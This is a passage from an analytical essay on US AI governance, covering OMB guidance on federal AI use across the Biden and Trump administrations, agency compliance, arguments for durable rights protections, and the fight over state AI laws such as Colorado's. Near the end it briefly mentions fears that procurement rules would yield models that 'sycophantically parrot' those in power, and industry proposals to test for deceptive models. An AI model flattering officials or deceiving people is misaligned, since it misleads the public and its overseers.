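Part of the answer is that Congress had required a memo. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, with public input, and to address bias and unintended consequences. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 repeated that requirement, mandated public inventories and directed OMB to draw on the principles in EO 13960. Trump could revoke EO 14110 but not these statutes. They explain why OMB had to issue some guidance and why it had to cover civil rights. They explain the duty to shut systems down less well, because the instruction to write minimum practices had come from Biden's order.

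Trump issued EO 13960 in December 2020, and neither he nor Biden revoked it. It lists nine principles for government AI, including that systems should be accurate, regularly monitored and accountable. The explanation of the first principle mentions civil rights, but none of the nine mentions equity. Agencies complied poorly at first, but EO 13960 remained in force after the order that required more of them was revoked.

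Some of the people were also the same. Lynne Parker worked on AI at OSTP in Trump's first term, stayed for a time under Biden, and co-wrote a 2022 post about OSTP's AI work that covered the AI Bill of Rights. She was back as OSTP's second-in-command when the 2025 memo came out. Michael Kratsios, the chief technology officer of the first Trump administration, now ran OSTP. Friedler and Selbst add that OMB would not have wanted to write a memo from scratch and take public comment on it again.

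They put more weight on a structural argument. An agency can't work out from a principle such as "be accountable" whom to appoint or what to test. But OMB can't write separate rules for some 2,000 uses of AI, which range from spotting invasive bullfrogs to estimating veterans' risk of suicide. OMB needs a document specific enough to check compliance against and general enough for every agency to apply. Friedler and Selbst call such documents "intermediate instruments", and argue that any administration wanting consistent use of AI across the government will need one.

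This is a persuasive explanation of why a memo was needed, but it explains little about the memo's contents. Canada, which they discuss themselves, meets the same need with a questionnaire. Departments fill it in to get a risk score, and a higher score brings stricter procedures and requires more senior approval. A department can lower its score by adding safeguards, whereas OMB requires every practice regardless. The Trump administration could have adopted a similar system or written a much shorter list. Instead it mostly edited Biden's text, probably as much because of convenience and Trump's earlier order as because of structural necessity. The argument also gives no reason for notice or the opt-out to survive, since a memo can do its administrative job without either.

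Other readers also saw continuity. Brookings published *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, and the Federation of American Scientists found elements similar to Biden's in a "more flexible, agency-driven model".

### The memo in use

That flexibility makes the results depend on the agency. Friedler and Selbst show how differently two departments reported risks under the old rules. For a model that predicts suicide risk, Veterans Affairs described possible overreliance by clinicians, possible bias and declining performance. The Justice Department wrote "None" under key risks for every deployed system it had to assess, including ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector with well-known accuracy problems.

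Agencies' reports under the 2025 memo have also been uneven. Their first compliance plans were due by the end of September 2025. The trade publication FedScoop found roughly 20, which showed that some agencies had got further than others with high-impact uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still required agencies to report each high-impact use individually.

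After the deadline of 3 April 2026, FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had complied. It reported that Labor, NASA, Veterans Affairs, State, the General Services Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency had met the requirements. Others still had steps to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. Some had reclassified systems so that the requirements no longer applied. Reclassifying may be a fair correction or a way to avoid the requirements, and the looser procedure for rebutting the presumption makes it harder for outsiders to tell which.

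The memo was still shaping decisions in late August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised on AI in federal hiring. The agency concluded that tools that help evaluate applicants, or check quality before a job offer, probably do not count as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Yet OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening and hiring when the AI is a principal basis for the decision. The most likely way to reconcile the two is to say that the tool only assists and a person decides, a reading the 2024 memo also allowed.

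## Whether rights protections should outlast the administration that wrote them

OMB gave people notice and an opt-out in March 2024 and took both away in April 2025, after one change of president. Venkatasubramanian's statements suggest he thinks such protections should not depend on an election. He does not seem to have made the whole argument in one place, but it can be pieced together, with some gaps:

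1. Automated decisions harm people in the same ways whoever is president. This is inferred. He has described the harms many times without linking them to a particular government.
2. A protection that rests on a president's order is insecure. This is also inferred, mainly from his complaint in 2024 that senators were not building on Biden's executive actions.
3. Companies will not supply the protections voluntarily. He came close to stating this to senators in October 2023, but in January 2025 he called it a "live experiment".
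4. The protections therefore need a firmer basis. He asked Congress for legislation in 2023, but his stated reasons were competition between companies and their uncertainty about future rules. That he also wants a law because it would last is an inference.

### The August 2025 article

He came closest to the full argument in *Trump's AI Strategy Is At War With Itself* (Venkatasubramanian, Samaras and Donovan, 2025), written with two former OSTP colleagues. They were responding to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released that July, and their main complaint was that the administration was undermining its own goals. They wrote that it wanted better ways to evaluate AI but was asking NIST to remove references to bias and misinformation from its risk framework. It wanted high-quality data for science while destroying government data sets that medical researchers relied on. It wanted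 more electricity while obstructing wind and solar power, and foreign customers while antagonizing their governments.

Two of the plan's proposals directly concern rights. One told agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding federal money, which the three called a "backdoor moratorium" on state laws. The other would make companies that sell AI to the government certify that their models were "free from ideological bias". They thought the plan's wording in both cases was too vague to mean anything except "it is what I say it is". They wrote that when they worked under Biden on guidelines about algorithmic discrimination, they spent days with lawyers from the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division to match the wording to core civil rights protections. They wanted developers to know what to do and when they had done enough.

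This is a good argument for precise rules, because vague rules let whoever holds office decide who has complied. But the Biden-era documents also had vague terms, including the Blueprint's "meaningfully impact". Consulting government lawyers also gives less security than it might seem to. In 2026 the same department challenged a state's rules on algorithmic discrimination in court.

### Do the harms and the protections depend on who governs?

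Some harms don't depend on who is president. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Administration Takes Aim at AI Accountability Laws* (2025) gives examples of AI systems that led to the wrong person being imprisoned and workers being fired by mistake. The Biden and Trump administrations both told agencies to test high-stakes systems, which suggests they agreed about this kind of error.

Administrations disagree about disparities between groups. In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, Trump treated laws against algorithmic discrimination as forcing developers to alter "truthful outputs", according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). On that view, correcting a model for bias is the harm. An election doesn't change a model's error rates for each group, but it may change whether the government thinks they need fixing. The first premise is therefore weakest for the Blueprint's protection against discrimination.

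The revocation of EO 14110 shows how easily an executive order can be undone, but statutes can be fragile too. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024, and its governor, Jared Polis, signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original had taken effect, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The original law therefore never bound anyone, while the 2024 memo, which lasted only a year, got agencies to assess and test systems, and much of it survived in the next memo. A law is still harder to undo than an order, but it also needs people in office who want to keep it.

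### A federal statute

Venkatasubramanian has wanted a federal law since at least 2022, but he has not wanted anyone to wait for it. His sharpest comments on Congress came in May 2024, when a bipartisan group led by Senator Chuck Schumer published a "roadmap" for AI policy. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected the reactions. Venkatasubramanian wrote that he felt "disappointment and sadness", and he wondered whether the senators had used ChatGPT to write the roadmap. He said they had paid "superficial lip service" to civil rights, bias and accountability, and had not acknowledged the Blueprint, EO 14110 or OMB's guidance, or tried to "consolidate or build on" them.

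Trump revoked the order eight months later, which makes the complaint look prescient, though Venkatasubramanian did not predict a revocation. In the same collection, Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union described what a statute might contain, and his list covers most of the Blueprint: notice, audits, human alternatives, and an end to systems whose harms nobody can mitigate.

But Congress could pass a law that removes protections. In December 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn introduced a bill that would write the administration's deregulatory approach into a single national framework, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*. The Democrats' sweep in the November 2026 midterms makes such a law less likely but doesn't guarantee a protective one. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown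 Might be Good for AI Developers*, credit the victories partly to anger about data centres, a different issue from biased decisions. Any bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

A durable law can also go out of date. Policymakers designed many of their policy tools for predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applicants. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that some of the assumptions behind those tools fail for generative AI. Congress may leave a poor definition in place for decades, while OMB can rewrite a memo in months.

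### State law and the campaign against it

In 2022 Venkatasubramanian hoped that state legislators would put the Blueprint's principles into bills. He has since spent more time studying such bills than promoting them. His centre at Brown and the American Civil Liberties Union analysed 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between 2023 and April 2025. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit et al., 2026), which he co-wrote, describes how legislators copy from templates. A model bill from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law was the basis for the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 and shares substantial language with 11 other bills. Another template, reportedly promoted by the human resources company Workday, appeared in seven state bills. Industry and civil rights groups can therefore both influence state law.

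In March 2026 the centre launched a public database of AI bills. "This is not advocacy", he told the student newspaper, The Brown Daily Herald, in *Brown researchers launch database breaking down world of AI legislation* (2026), so his work on the database is poor evidence that he supports any particular bill.

Opponents of state regulation first tried to stop it through Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a large budget bill. Supporters argued that states could still use civil rights, consumer protection and product defect law, as R Street Institute's *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* explains. Forty attorneys general opposed the moratorium, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*. Congressional Republicans tried again that November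 through the annual defence bill. Venkatasubramanian's clearest comment on these efforts is the phrase "backdoor moratorium", by which he and his co-authors meant that the White House was using federal money to get what the Senate had refused.

Trump went further on 11 December 2025 with an order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, directed the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous, and authorised agencies to withhold money from states that kept them. It exempted child safety laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, and Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* notes that this one does not try to. State laws stay enforceable until a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

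The first big test was in Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the state's 2024 AI law, arguing that it violated free speech and equal protection. The task force joined the case on xAI's side. According to the local magazine Yellow Scene, the federal government had never before tried to get a state's AI law struck down. On 27 April a judge paused enforcement with the agreement of the state's attorney general, who cited the rewrite of the law already under way.

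Colorado's replacement law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also leaves out bias audits and a diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). Companies will still have to tell people when an automated tool materially influenced an important decision about them, but nobody will have to check whether the tool rejects some groups unfairly. OMB made nearly the opposite choice in 2025, when it kept testing and dropped notice.

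The federal campaign probably influenced this outcome but did not start it. Polis had asked for revisions when he signed the original law in 2024, and legislators had already delayed it in August 2025, as LexBlog recounts. Polis also supported the moratorium, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

The order has not stopped states from legislating. *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026) reports, from legislatures' figures, that states introduced 1,539 AI bills in 2026 and enacted 280. These totals are a poor guide to rights protections, since about 30% of the bills in the Brown sample concerned task forces and many others dealt with deepfakes. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) found that states had already begun moving from sweeping frameworks to narrower transparency rules in 2025, before Trump signed the order. It is harder to tell whether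 the threat to withhold money has changed any state's law.

Even without federal pressure, state law protects people unevenly. In *Balancing Innovation and Human Rights*, Pascual proposes a federal minimum that states could exceed. This would solve the problem, but Congress would have to enact it.

### Technical standards

Standards can outlast a government if companies build them into contracts and products. NIST's framework is the main American standard on AI risk, and in 2025 Venkatasubramanian and his co-authors objected to the administration's attempt to remove the subject of bias from it. But NIST is a federal agency, so a new administration can have its standards rewritten without asking Congress. The framework is also voluntary, so companies can ignore the original or any revision.

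### The case against making them permanent

Trump promised during his campaign to repeal EO 14110, and the 2024 Republican platform called it "dangerous", according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, so voters could have known what he would do. Nobody had voted on the Blueprint, and Biden had put its ideas into force by executive order. If a president may do that, a successor may reverse it, and officials who try to make their policies irreversible are taking a choice away from the electorate.

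This is a convincing defence of the revocation, but it does not count against the statute Venkatasubramanian asked for, since elected legislators pass statutes and can repeal them. It also counts against the December order, because state legislators have mandates too, and the Senate had just refused almost unanimously to override them. Venkatasubramanian does not seem to have answered the objection.

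The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the rules themselves. Its spring 2025 article, *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation*, compares them to punishing a library because a bigot borrowed its books. It argues that the Blueprint and Biden's order treated algorithms as "deeply harmful" and in need of heavy control by design, and that states were now copying this attitude. Under laws like Colorado's, a business would need a risk plan and an impact assessment for every covered use. The article argues that fear of negligence suits would lead developers to censor their models, and that managers would stop employees from experimenting. Using an estimate for the EU's AI Act, it suggests that compliance could add 5–15% to spending on AI, and perhaps more for general-purpose models.

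The first charge is unfair to the Blueprint. In the foreword, OSTP used "deeply harmful" to describe particular outcomes, such as hiring algorithms that reproduce existing inequities, and added that these were "not inevitable". The library comparison works better for chatbots, which produce speech, than for a score that decides who gets a flat. The cost estimate is for a different law, but a small firm could still face a real burden.

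R Street's writers also argue that existing law already covers discrimination by software. They cite a 2023 statement in which four federal agencies, including the EEOC and the Justice Department, promised to enforce it. That argument weakened in April 2025, when Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. State law and private lawsuits remain, but people have to know that software was involved before they can sue over it.

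R Street makes its best point, about durability, when it asks supporters of these laws to imagine their political opponents using the same powers over AI. Venkatasubramanian and his co-authors had a similar fear that summer, when they warned that the administration's procurement rules would produce models that "sycophantically parrot talking points of those in power". He has not replied to R Street directly, but he comes closest when he insists on precise wording tied to civil rights law. Such wording would limit what a hostile official could do with a permanent rule, if courts enforced it.

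### The live experiment by December 2026

When Venkatasubramanian used the phrase, he was asking whether companies would adopt good practices without being made to. Some AI company leaders now want more than voluntary measures to address the dangers of powerful models. In June 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for stronger regulation, including government intervention (Leath, *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI*, 2026). A month later, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body to test new models. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but models would later have to pass before release in the United States (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

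These proposals support his doubts about voluntary governance, but they concern cyberattacks, biological weapons and deceptive models. Neither would help someone a hiring tool wrongly rejected. The most visible corporate act on rights in this period is xAI's lawsuit, but one company's lawsuit is not evidence of how thousands of employers, landlords and lenders behave. It is hard to find a count of how many of them voluntarily test for bias, tell people about automated decisions or offer an appeal.

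The experiment also lacks a comparison group, because Colorado replaced its law before any company had to comply. The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Researchers could then compare what companies disclose in Colorado with what they disclose elsewhere. They would learn less about discrimination, because Colorado, like most other states, will not require companies to look for it.
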